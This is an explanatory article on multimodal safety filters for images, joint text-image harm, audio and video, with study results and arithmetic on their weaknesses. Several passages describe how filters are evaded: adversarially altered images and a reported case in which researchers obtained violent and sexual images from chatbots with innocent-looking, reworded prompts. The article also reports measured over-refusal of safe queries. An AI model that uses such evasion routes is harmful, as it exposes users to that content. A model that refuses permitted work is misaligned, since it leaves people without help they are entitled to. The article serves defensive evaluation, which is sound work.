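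Random processing is harder for attackers to anticipate. *SmoothGuard* (2025) describes a defence that adds random noise to the input, groups the model's answers by similarity and picks one from the largest group. It made multimodal models more resistant to altered images and kept their performance on ordinary tasks competitive, but the model has to generate several answers instead of one. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a related method, MMCert, mathematically guarantees that a multimodal model's output will stay the same if changes to the input stay within a stated limit. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as turning a photograph into a painting.

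Adversarial training includes altered pictures in the training data, so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with FARE, a version of CLIP trained this way, as the image encoder of a multimodal model. The pictures in the table were altered by up to 1.6% of the brightness range. Higher scores are better, and caption scores can exceed 100.

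| Task | CLIP, unaltered | CLIP, altered | FARE, unaltered | FARE, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing captions | 121.3 | 12.9 | 108.7 | 67.2 |
| Answering questions that need outside knowledge | 56.3 | 11.7 | 52.4 | 30.4 |
| Answering questions about text in pictures | 42.9 | 6.2 | 31.0 | 15.5 |

The FARE encoder did far better on altered pictures but worse on unaltered ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off as typical of adversarial training. On unaltered pictures, the loss was 10% for captions and 28% for questions about text, so a safety filter that uses FARE might miss more written slurs and threats in ordinary uploads. Training on one type of input can also make a model easier to mislead through another, as *Safety in Embodied AI* reports for systems that combine several sensors.

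Ordinary safety training may provide some protection without these drawbacks. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on UnsafeBench, its average robust accuracy rose from about 70% to 95% on images from that collection and was 91% on generated pictures from elsewhere. It kept at least 88% of its correct verdicts in every test. The training included no altered pictures, so the improvement is surprisingly large, and stronger tests might reduce it.

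A service can also run two guard models with different image encoders, but it then has to decide what to do when they disagree. If it blocks any picture that either model flags, an attacker has to mislead both models to get a harmful picture through, but only one to get an altered harmless picture blocked. Blocking only when both agree would stop nearly all the false alarms in Shi and colleagues' test, where few pictures triggered a second model, but would let through any harmful picture that one model missed. The service could instead send disagreements to a person or a slower model, although an attacker could then overload that review with altered harmless pictures.

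## Harm that the text or the image alone does not show

Someone sends a chatbot a photograph of a railway track and writes that they are tired and that it is beautiful there. The photograph could come from a travel blog, and the message could describe the end of a long walk. Together, they may mean that the person is thinking about suicide. This is joint harm, which arises from text and image together when each looks harmless alone. A good chatbot would respond with concern and offer help, but it can do that only if some part of the system evaluates the message and the photograph together.

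### Why two correct filters miss it

Suppose a service checks messages with a text filter and photographs with an image filter, and flags a post if either filter finds a problem. The table combines two messages with two photographs.

| Message | Railway track | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm tired, and it's beautiful here." | Possible danger | Harmless |
| "Where is this?" | Harmless | Harmless |

The text filter doesn't receive the photographs, so it classifies the message about being tired the same way with either one. If it flags the message, it also flags the harmless post from the beach. The image filter has the same problem with the two posts that show the track. Since the message and the photograph are each harmless alone, both filters correctly pass them. The service therefore misses the danger, and would still miss it if either filter were more accurate.

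The service could lower both thresholds until the filters flag messages about being tired and pictures of railway tracks. Suppose that, of 100,000 posts, 2,000 show a track or a similarly dangerous place, 3,000 have a message about being tired, and 10 have both and are real warnings. About 60 harmless posts will also have both by chance. The filters would then flag about 4,930 posts, all but 10 of them harmless.

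Flagging only the posts that trigger both filters would reduce the number flagged to 70, including all 10 warnings. That is far better, but the builder has to know in advance which harmless-looking places and messages are dangerous together.

Some joint harm also defeats any rule that adds a score for the text to a score for the image. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, give the example of chrysanthemums, which some cultures associate with mourning, so bringing them to a wedding is offensive. Suppose that party balloons are just as offensive at a funeral, while chrysanthemums are fine at a funeral and balloons are fine at a wedding. Let c and b be the image scores for chrysanthemums and balloons, and w and f the text scores for a wedding and a funeral. To flag only the offensive combinations, a filter with threshold θ needs

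c + w > θ and b + f > θ

c + f ≤ θ and b + w ≤ θ

Adding the two conditions in the top line gives c + b + w + f > 2θ, and adding the two in the bottom line gives c + b + w + f ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no scores can meet all four conditions, and the filter has to interpret the picture in light of the text.

### Early tests of joint harm

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test of harm that arises only when text and image are combined. It has 167 cases written by people and 102 written with help from GPT-4o. Such cases are hard to produce. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions about 2,000 photographs, and only those 102 passed an automatic safety check and human review.

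The safety filters in Microsoft's GPT-4V service and Google's Gemini service rated about 95% and 96% of the cases as safe. The researchers took this to confirm that the inputs were harmless on their own, but it also means these filters would have let nearly all the joint harm through. The researchers then had 15 models answer the cases written by people. GPT-4V did best, answering 53% of them safely, and 13 models scored below 50%. All these models are now several generations old.

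Cui and colleagues call joint harm "multimodal implicit toxicity" and describe five ways in which text and image can produce it.

| How they combine | Example |
|---|---|
| The image changes what a word refers to | "Odd clothing" with a picture of an ethnic costume |
| The image supplies a setting | Telling jokes, with a picture of people in mourning |
| A symbol stands for something else | A clown used to express contempt |
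| The pair suggests an intention | "Follow someone" with a picture of a shadowy figure |
| The harm depends on cultural knowledge | Chrysanthemums for a wedding |

They built a dataset of 2,100 harmful text-image pairs, half of them posts and half chatbot prompts, and collected chatbots' answers to some of the prompts. They then trained a guard model, ShieldVLM, to reason about the text and image together before giving a verdict. The table shows accuracy on test sets in which about half the items are harmful.

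| Filter | Posts | Prompts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Not tested | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 87.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| ShieldVLM | 89.1% | 91.2% | 74.8% |

OpenAI's moderation service accepts text and an image in one request, but it caught almost none of the harm that came only from combining them. Its F1 for harmful items was below 1%, and its accuracy was about the same as that of a filter that passes everything. On posts with explicit harm, its accuracy was 81%. A filter that accepts both inputs can therefore still miss joint harm if it detects only harm that one of them shows by itself.

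ShieldVLM's high scores may partly reflect how Cui and colleagues built the dataset. Nearly all the harmful posts have pictures made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, while the harmless posts used in training have real photographs from MS COCO, so a model could do well by learning to tell generated pictures from photographs. When the researchers trained ShieldVLM without the reasoning step, its average accuracy on joint harm barely changed (84.2% compared with 85.0%), but on explicit harm from other datasets it fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suspect that this version had learned superficial patterns. GPT-4o and Claude were not trained on this dataset, so this problem is less likely to affect their scores.

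### Apple's map of safe and unsafe combinations

The largest of these tests, Apple's *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), contains 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries in 15 categories of harm. People rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" means the content refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm, as in a history lesson. The three ratings can form 27 patterns, of which 17 occurred. One of the missing patterns is a clearly unsafe text in a safe combination, because no image can make such a text safe.

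The models had to give each combination one of the three ratings. When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, the models chose the correct rating about 90% of the time. When the image and the text were both safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The test probably contains only about 40 examples of joint harm in this strict sense, because Palaskar and colleagues compared 126 pairs of ratings for this pattern, and most items had three raters and therefore three pairs. With so few examples, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, but the fall from 90% is still too large to be chance. Unclear labels probably don't explain the fall either, because the raters agreed on 82.5% of these comparisons, slightly more than when everything was unsafe.

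The model misjudged some combinations even though it rated the image and the text correctly when it received each alone. These cases made up 34% of its wrong verdicts on combinations. The figure covers errors of every kind, such as calling a borderline combination safe, not only missed joint harm.

Misjudging the image or the text alone still matters. Palaskar and colleagues report how accurately six models rated images alone and texts alone. If a model's mistakes on the two are independent, these figures imply that it rates both correctly for 39% to 58% of all pairs. Among pairs that the models rated wrongly as a whole, they had rated both parts correctly in 34%. Wrong verdicts on pairs are thus more common when a model has misjudged the image or the text, and better recognition of each would probably prevent some of these errors.

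Telling a model to describe the image, restate the query and then consider them together helped only the weaker models. It raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8% to 54.4%, while Gemini 2.5's fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. In a simpler version of the task, with borderline content counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 74.6%. Individual human raters scored 91%, but the comparison favours them because each rater's own vote helped determine the correct label. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 date from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

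### Blocking too much or too little

A filter that flags any combination in which one part looks dangerous will also flag harmless ones. A photograph of a wartime atrocity with a question about when it happened may be part of a history lesson, but the models in Apple's test often classified such combinations as unsafe.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) measured false alarms on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which the image or the text may look unsafe alone, such as references to fictional scenes. One guard model, Nemotron-Guard-3.5, wrongly flagged 335 of them, or 78%. The rate on ordinary posts would be much lower, because few contain anything so suspicious.

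Changing a model's general instructions doesn't solve the problem. Palaskar and colleagues gave two models instructions that emphasised either avoiding harm or being helpful, and measured how often the models refused to answer.

| Model and emphasis | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, avoiding harm | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, being helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
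| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoiding harm | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, being helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With Gemini 1.5, the helpful instruction removed most of the unnecessary refusals, but the model then answered almost half of the unsafe queries. The instruction worked much like a threshold, changing how cautious the model was about everything. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse in all three columns with the helpful instruction, so the trade-off differs between models. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so its figures are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

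### Tests that a filter can pass with half the input

A filter can score well on a test of joint harm without combining text and image. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked five public tests in which safety is supposed to depend on both, and found that images alone predicted the labels in all five (*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*). In MMSafeAware, simple colour statistics perfectly separated the images in harmful items from those in harmless ones. In MSSBench, each of the 578 images has the same label with every request, so a filter can ignore the requests and still score well. The 428 pairs in the false-alarm test above come from MMSafeAware, but they are all harmless, so the colour shortcut doesn't explain why the guard model flagged so many.

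Pairing the same image with a harmful and a harmless request removes that shortcut but creates another. On such pairs, a classifier that received a plain grey picture instead of the photograph still had an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a test with the same structure as the table of railway and beach posts. It pairs both a safe scene and a hazardous one with a request to describe the scene and a request to act on it. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmful if the photograph shows spoiled food, but asking for a description is not. Both requests are harmless if the food is fresh.

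A filter that uses only the image gives both requests about the spoiled food the same score. It can therefore rank the unsafe combination first in only half of the groups of four. The usual measure would make this filter look better than it is. It ties with one of the three harmless combinations and can score the unsafe one above the other two, so its AUROC can reach

(0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.83

The researchers trained a simple classifier on internal vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B, taken after the model had processed both the image and the request. It ranked the unsafe combination first in 95.8% of the groups. A classifier given separately produced image and text vectors did so in 93.0%. With SmolVLM2, a smaller model, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%.

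Because these classifiers are linear, the one with separate vectors in effect adds an image score to a text score. It succeeded, so such a sum can detect most of the harm in this test, though it can't detect the harm in the wedding and funeral example. This is encouraging for services that already run two filters, but the classifiers aren't a working system, because their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67 on other tests.

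Harm in video can also come from a combination of speech, sound, writing and pictures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Explicit*, collected 7,110 short videos, including one in which the on-screen text, sound and pictures together present pregnancy as a reason to abandon a partner. Classifiers that used only the transcript, the pictures or the sound were 78.9%, 68.1% and 65.3% accurate, respectively. The researchers' method, which combines all three, reached 91.1%.

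Much of that difference may come from the method's stronger language model and its second round of reasoning. Qwen3-VL, the model it uses, reached only 74.3% when it received the video frames and the transcript without the extra steps. The classifier scored higher with the transcript alone, so adding more kinds of input doesn't always improve a filter. Most of the harmful videos show more familiar problems, such as violence and misinformation. Only 18% belong to the category for misleading social values, which the researchers added to capture implicit harm.

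### When a harmless request produces a harmful picture

A request to an image generator may show no sign of harm even when the resulting picture is plainly harmful. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained sexualised and graphically violent images from ChatGPT with innocent-looking requests that didn't ask for such content. The pictures included sexual violence and crime scenes, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). Mindgard's researchers also warned that people could use the weakness to make sexual deepfakes of real people.

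OpenAI replied that it had investigated and added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers said that small changes to the request still produced disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The published examples show that the failure happened, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

The weakness extended beyond OpenAI. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had obtained similar pictures from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Grok kept refusing when Axios tried the request itself, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a generator can respond differently to the same request.

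A filter that checks only requests can't reliably prevent a harmless-looking request from producing a violent picture. If the request is harmless on its face, the filter is right to pass it. Blocking all similar requests would also block ordinary ones, and blocking one wording may not catch another. The finished picture is easier to judge, because a violent scene is visible whatever the user typed.

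OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published two months before the BBC's report, shows how much checking the picture can add. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, generated pictures without blocking any, and counted how many of the forbidden ones each check would have caught. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons and can use tools before it generates an image.

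| Mode | Violating images | Caught by the prompt check | Caught by the image check | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

With only the prompt check, 23% of the violating images would have reached users in standard mode and 52% in thinking mode. According to OpenAI, thinking mode turns many harmful requests into safe ones, so it produces fewer violating images. Those that remain probably come from less obvious requests, which would explain why the prompt check misses a larger share of them.

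The prompt check is still useful because, in thinking mode, it caught 49 images that the image check missed. If the two checks made independent mistakes, both would miss about 2.9% of the violating images in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9% and 12.5%, so their mistakes were close to independent.

These figures count only images that OpenAI's automated grader flagged as violations, so they leave out any violations it also missed. The prompts were designed to produce forbidden images, and many may have been more explicit than Mindgard's. The prompt check would probably do worse on requests whose wording doesn't suggest the resulting image.

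OpenAI checks the request, the generator's input and the finished picture. None of these checks stopped the BBC's examples, but outsiders can't tell which one should have. The check on the request may have worked correctly, and ChatGPT may then have turned the request into a more explicit instruction that the check on the generator's input missed. The check on the finished picture may have failed to detect the content, classified it as acceptable under the policy, or not run at all.

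OpenAI's statement refers to a type of prompt, which suggests that at least part of the fix was to the checks on requests. That would fit the researchers' report that reworded prompts still worked, but OpenAI didn't say which checks it changed. Finding out where the failure occurred would require each check's result for those images, which OpenAI has not published.

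## Audio and video

Audio filters apply a written policy using the same three designs as image filters. A conversion filter transcribes the speech and checks the transcript. An embedding filter compares the recording's vector with the vectors of written descriptions such as "a gunshot". A guard model receives both the audio itself and the policy. For video, a filter usually examines only a small sample of the frames.

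CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining), a 2022 model, extended the embedding design to sound by applying CLIP's method to recordings paired with captions. A filter built on CLAP can list sounds that no transcript would contain, but its builder still has to choose the descriptions and thresholds, as with images.

### What a transcript leaves out

Someone can say "see you tomorrow" as a goodbye or as a threat, and the transcript is the same either way. A medical experiment in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures this loss of information. Speakers read standard test sentences aloud, some while in pain and some not. A classifier that used the sound distinguished the two only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, while one that used the words scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

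Some harmful recordings contain no words. *Beyond Content* (2026) gives the example of sexual moaning. It also points out that an earlier public dataset of toxic speech has labels based only on the text, so a classifier trained on it gets no examples of harm in the sound alone. *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin speech, separates toxic remarks into those with aggressive wording, a sarcastic tone or a threatening intent. A transcript preserves the wording but may lose the sarcasm. It also doesn't show whether the speaker is a child or whether the voice imitates a politician.

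Speech recognisers also make mistakes. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the usual error rate on noisy speech at 8% to 12% of words. If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong and its errors are independent, it will correctly transcribe all three words of a three-word threat 73% of the time (0.9³). Real errors cluster in poor recordings. In the pain experiment, the recogniser got 5.3% of words wrong on the cleanest audio and 24.2% on the worst, where it would transcribe the same threat correctly only 44% of the time. Switching languages mid-sentence also causes errors, because a recogniser that expects one language may transcribe the other as similar-sounding nonsense.

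### Listening directly compared with reading a transcript

The largest comparison slightly favours transcripts, although these losses suggest that a filter should use the sound itself. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) collected short clips of speech in 30 languages, which native speakers labelled as toxic or not. Its classifier uses SONAR, a shared embedding for speech and text, so it can take either the recording or its transcript. The classifier learned from labelled examples rather than a written policy, but the comparison is still useful because only the form of the input changes.

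The table gives results on the test clips. For each language, the researchers measured both recall figures at the same precision.

| Language | AUROC, sound | AUROC, transcript | Recall, sound | Recall, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 | 23% | 67% |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 | 32% | 74% |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 | 84% | 52% |
| Mandarin | 0.78 | 0.74 | 35% | 16% |
| Average of all 30 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 48% | 58% |

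Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that transcript quality explains why the better method differs between languages. They acknowledge that their selection of clips favoured transcripts, because they used text classifiers to find clips likely to be toxic. Annotators could mark a clip as toxic for its aggressive tone, but a clip with harmless words and a hostile tone was unlikely to be collected. SONAR's speech encoder is also designed to place a spoken sentence close to its written form, so it probably discards much of the tone. The test therefore mainly compares two ways of extracting the words.

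In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) of the company FutureAGI describe a guard model that processes sound directly. They trained it on text, images and audio in four categories. All the audio is synthetic. A speech generator read the text examples aloud in various accents and emotions, sometimes with background noise, and each recording kept the label of its text. The table gives F1 for detecting violations, using the version of the model they chose for each category.

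| Category | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 82.7% | 76.7% |
| Sexism | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| Privacy | 74.7% | 50.9% |
| Attempts to override a model's rules | 96.6% | 95.0% |

The recordings contain the same words as the texts, so the model extracts meaning less reliably from sound than from text. Its performance drops most on privacy violations, perhaps because they depend on exact names and numbers, though the test has only 121 of them in each form. Avinash and colleagues did not test the model on transcripts of the recordings. It would probably score about as well on accurate transcripts as on the original texts, so transcribing audio before filtering it may well be better when the harm is in the words.

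They argue for direct listening because transcripts lose tone, but their data can't test this advantage. The program chose the voices' emotions at random and copied the labels from the text, so a harmless sentence in a menacing voice is still labeled harmless. Training on such examples rewards the model for ignoring tone.

### Scoring the words and the voice separately

A filter can also do both. AudioGuard, the system that Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe, sends the transcript to one classifier and the sound to another, then combines their scores through rules. A rule might block a clip only if

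score for "public figure's voice" ≥ 0.5 and score for "misinformation" ≥ 0.5

Under this rule, an imitation of a politician talking about the weather would pass. An operator can change the rules without retraining, but only by recombining categories that the classifiers already detect. These cover 15 kinds of harmful speech, children's voices, more than 6,000 public figures and sounds such as gunfire or screams, but not an angry or threatening tone.

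To test the system, Kang and colleagues generated speech that pairs harmful content with a child's or a public figure's voice, along with similar but harmless clips. They scored each model's verdict on the words and on the voice.

| Model | Words correct | Voice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% |
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% |

The low scores for voices are weak evidence that general models are poor at detecting harm in audio. For a public figure's voice, the model had to give the right name, and developers may have trained commercial models not to identify people by voice, whereas AudioGuard's sound classifier was trained on a fixed list of names.

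The test also can't show how often transcripts fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept harmful clips only if existing transcript filters had missed them. Some of the published figures contradict each other. On a set of clips made with a commercial voice generator, AudioGuard is reported to get the voice right 79.0% of the time, but both the voice and the words right 89.0% of the time. For sounds without speech, Gemini 3's accuracy is 57.3% in one table and 74.9% in another.

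Kang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that are useful to anyone building a conversion filter. In the first, they converted some of the training text to speech and back so that the text classifier learned from typical recognition errors, which raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%. In the second, they tested the classifier, trained only on English, on clips translated into 16 other languages. F1 fell from 86.2% in English to 69.2% in French and 56.2% in Hindi. Each clip uses one language, so the test doesn't cover speakers who mix languages.

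### Natural speech is harder than spoken prompts

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained a single guard model for text, images, audio and video. They took 181,000 examples from existing safety datasets and had larger models write out the reasoning behind each label. The guard model first learned to copy this reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts and penalised needlessly long answers.

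The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 86.0% on five audio tests, with scores ranging from 45.4% to 100%. The perfect score is on a spoken version of AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. Since every instruction is harmful, a filter that flags everything would also score 100%. The lowest score is on MuTox, which contains natural speech, even though the model had trained on other MuTox clips.

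Another of the tests, from the chip company Nvidia, appears to be a spoken version of the text test Aegis 2.0; both have 1,928 items. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 86.5% on the text and 80.3% on the speech, a drop similar to Protect's on toxicity. Converting text prompts into speech is a reasonable way to test whether a filter can still classify the words when they are spoken, but it barely tests how well the filter handles real conversations or harm that comes from the voice.

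### How many frames a filter needs

To check a video, a service can give sampled frames to an image filter or a guard model, caption them for a text filter, and check the soundtrack separately. The frame checks can only find harm in the sampled frames.

Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video lie 75 seconds apart. If a harmful clip lasts L seconds, starts at a random time, and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame falls within the clip is

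P = min(1, L / g)

For a two-second clip, this is 2/75, or about 2.7%, so the filter will miss about 97% of such clips even if it classifies every frame correctly.

Checking more frames helps a filter catch harmful content, but it uses more tokens. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that InternVL2, an open vision-language model, uses 256 tokens per frame. The table applies that figure to a ten-minute video with a two-second harmful clip.

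| Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance of sampling the clip | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 | 2.7% | 2,048 |
| 16 | 37.5 | 5.3% | 4,096 |
| 32 | 18.8 | 10.7% | 8,192 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 42.7% | 32,768 |
| 600 | 1 | 100% | 153,600 |

Sampling one frame per second captures every two-second clip, usually with two frames, but for a ten-minute video it takes 75 times as many tokens as sampling eight frames. An hour of video would take over 900,000 tokens. Sampling at this rate would still miss half of all half-second clips.

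False alarms also add up over frames, as they do over sections of a picture. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, its errors are independent, and a single flagged frame blocks the whole video. It would then block 7.7% of harmless videos at eight frames and 99.8% at 600. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent and the real increase is much smaller, but a threshold that works for single pictures may still be too strict for long videos.

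A service can save computation by checking videos in two stages. In *SafeLens* (2026), a small captioning model and a simple classifier quickly settle clear cases, and only unclear videos go to a slower model that reasons about the written policy.

### Harmful clips that video models fail to report

Models also miss harm in videos for reasons other than sampling. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, added harmful material to 200 ordinary videos in three ways, keeping it clearly visible to people. They asked five open video-language models whether each video contained the relevant kind of harm. The table shows how often the answer was no, averaged over the five models.

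| Where the harm appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole screen, for a few seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| A small area of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Blended into every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling explains only part of the result in the top row. In the researchers' example, a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video with a four-second harmful clip. The frames are 8 seconds apart, so about half of such clips should appear in at least one frame. If the tests were similar, the models must often have received a harmful frame and still answered no. In the other two rows, every sampled frame contained the harm, so taking more frames would not have helped.

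Cao and colleagues blame two later steps. To save computation, many models merge neighbouring visual tokens, sometimes keeping only a quarter of them, and this merging can erase small details. The language model may then give too little weight to the remaining visual tokens. As evidence, they found that one model's image encoder alone identified harmful videos much more often than the complete model did.

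The researchers were mainly concerned about people who rely on automatic summaries, but they measured the models' answers to a direct question. Because such a question names the harm to look for, the models would probably leave the harm out of a free summary at least as often. A conversion filter that checked only these summaries would therefore pass most of the videos. All five models are small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and newer or larger models may do better.

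### Choosing frames by event

Chen and colleagues' guard model, SafeWatch, divides a video into events and takes one frame from each. If a two-second stabbing interrupts a long interview, the stabbing should count as a separate event and get its own frame. But if someone briefly shows a weapon during the interview, SafeWatch may treat the whole scene as one event and choose a frame without the weapon. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 94.6% for finding the boundaries between events, but this score doesn't measure how often the chosen frame shows the harm.

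SafeWatch also saves time by processing each rule in the policy separately, so the order of the rules has little effect, and by keeping only the visual tokens most relevant to each rule. Chen and colleagues report that discarding up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The model learned from a collection of two million real and generated videos in six categories. The table gives its accuracy on test videos from the same collection.

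| Category | GPT-4o, real videos | SafeWatch, real videos | SafeWatch, generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 81.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Harassment and bullying | 31.8% | 71.3% | 53.3% |
| Violence | 48.1% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| Misinformation | 14.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Illegal activities | 59.4% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Extremism | 25.3% | 73.7% | 77.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

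Most of the improvement comes from the training data. InternVL2-8B, the model SafeWatch started from, was 29.1% accurate on the real videos. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised this to 62.0%, so SafeWatch's new design and the remaining training added about 11 of the 43.5 percentage points gained.

The comparison with GPT-4o probably exaggerates SafeWatch's advantage. Several AI models proposed and debated the labels, and people checked only a sample, so SafeWatch may partly have learned how those models apply the categories. On XD-Violence, an older collection of violent footage, SafeWatch scored 93.8% and GPT-4o scored 92.2%. The gap was much larger on FVC, a set of genuine and misleading videos, where SafeWatch scored 79.8% and GPT-4o scored 44.4%. But SafeWatch can't check facts, so it has to rely on signs of manipulation and other clues in the video.

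Some of the generated videos come from text prompts, including captions of the real videos. Chen and colleagues say the harassment score was low because the generators couldn't depict such complicated behaviour convincingly. A video generated from a prompt about bullying may not clearly show bullying, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable judgments of unclear videos.

SafeWatch's accuracy also depends on how its policy is worded. Average accuracy fell from the usual 72.6% to 64.5% when the researchers changed the policy to allow one subcategory. Rewording and reordering the rules lowered it almost as much, to 64.7%, so unfamiliar wording probably explains most of the first drop.

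### Harm in the order of events

A filter that judges every frame correctly may still misjudge the video, because the meaning can depend on the order of the frames. For example, one frame might show a man holding a wallet next to a woman's open bag, and another might show the wallet inside the bag. If the wallet starts in the bag, the video probably shows a theft, but if it starts in his hand, he may be returning something she dropped.

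A filter that scores each frame separately and keeps the highest score can't distinguish these videos, because

max(s₁, s₂) = max(s₂, s₁)

Averaging the scores has the same problem. The filter needs a model that receives the frames in order, including frames from before and after the wallet moves. If the program samples a frame every 75 seconds, it may miss both.

Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument for GuardReasoner-Omni, giving the example of a tutorial on building a dangerous device in which no single frame is harmful but the sequence is. They don't test whether the model uses the order of the frames, for example by comparing its verdicts on original and shuffled versions. In training, the model received one frame per second, up to 128 frames. If the frames are evenly spaced, those from a ten-minute video are about 4.7 seconds apart, so a quick action could fall between two of them.

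GuardReasoner-Omni's results on video are mixed. The larger version was slightly more accurate than SafeWatch on XD-Violence (94.9% against 93.8%), but less accurate on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos (89.7% against 96.4%), and on FVC (57.4% against 79.8%). On SafeSora, which pairs text prompts with videos generated from them, its F1 was 57.9%. The model receives both the prompt and the video in that test, so a correct verdict may come from the prompt rather than the video.

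The wording of the instructions may explain the most extreme result in the comparison. Qwen3-Omni, a general model that accepts all four kinds of input, had an F1 of 0% on UCF-Crime, so it caught none of the harmful videos. The question in the instructions was whether "the human user's request" was harmful, and a surveillance video of a robbery isn't a request. Qwen3-Omni may have recognised the robbery and still correctly answered the question as written.

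The sound can change the meaning of a video too. A bang over runners at a starting line is part of a race, but the same bang over a fleeing crowd may be a shooting. A service that checks the frames and the soundtrack separately misses this connection. SafeWatch examines only the frames. GuardReasoner-Omni accepts both video and audio, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly contain one kind of input alone or text paired with one other kind. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge an ordinary video with its soundtrack.

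## How to test whether a filter covers every modality

A filter can have a high average score and still miss almost all harmful requests in one modality. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni on harmful requests. The filter caught 87% of them in typed text, 97% in pictures and 99% in speech, but only 8% in videos.

An average score can easily hide a filter's failure in one modality. Zhu and colleagues weight GuardReasoner-Omni's average F1 by the number of items in each test, and their tests range from about 100 to 14,000 items. If a model scored 0% on the smallest test and 90% on the largest, its weighted average across the two would be 89.4%. A coverage test therefore has to report a separate score for each kind of harm in each modality.

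### A grid of categories and forms

The tester lists every category in the written policy and, for each one, every form in which the harm could reach the filter. Listing only the modalities could leave gaps untested, because a filter that recognises a photograph of a robbery may miss a painting of one. The table shows invented examples for a policy that bans threats and violence with guns.

| Form | Harmful item | Harmless near-match |
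|---|---|---|
| Typed text | "He aimed a pistol at the cashier" | "He aimed a camera at the cashier" |
| Photograph | A man aiming a pistol at a cashier | The same man aiming a camera |
| Painting | The pistol scene in oils | The camera scene in oils |
| Busy scene | The pistol scene in a corner of a crowded shop | The camera scene in the same corner |
| Writing in a picture | A handwritten threat to shoot the cashier | A handwritten thank-you note |
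| Speech | The threat read aloud | The thank-you note read aloud |
| Sound without speech | A gunshot and screams | A firework and cheers |
| Short clip in a long video | Two seconds of the pistol scene | Two seconds of the camera scene |
| Order of events in a video | A pistol fires, then a man falls | A man trips, then a starting pistol fires |
| Text and image together | "See you at work tomorrow" with a pistol | The same message with a cup of coffee |

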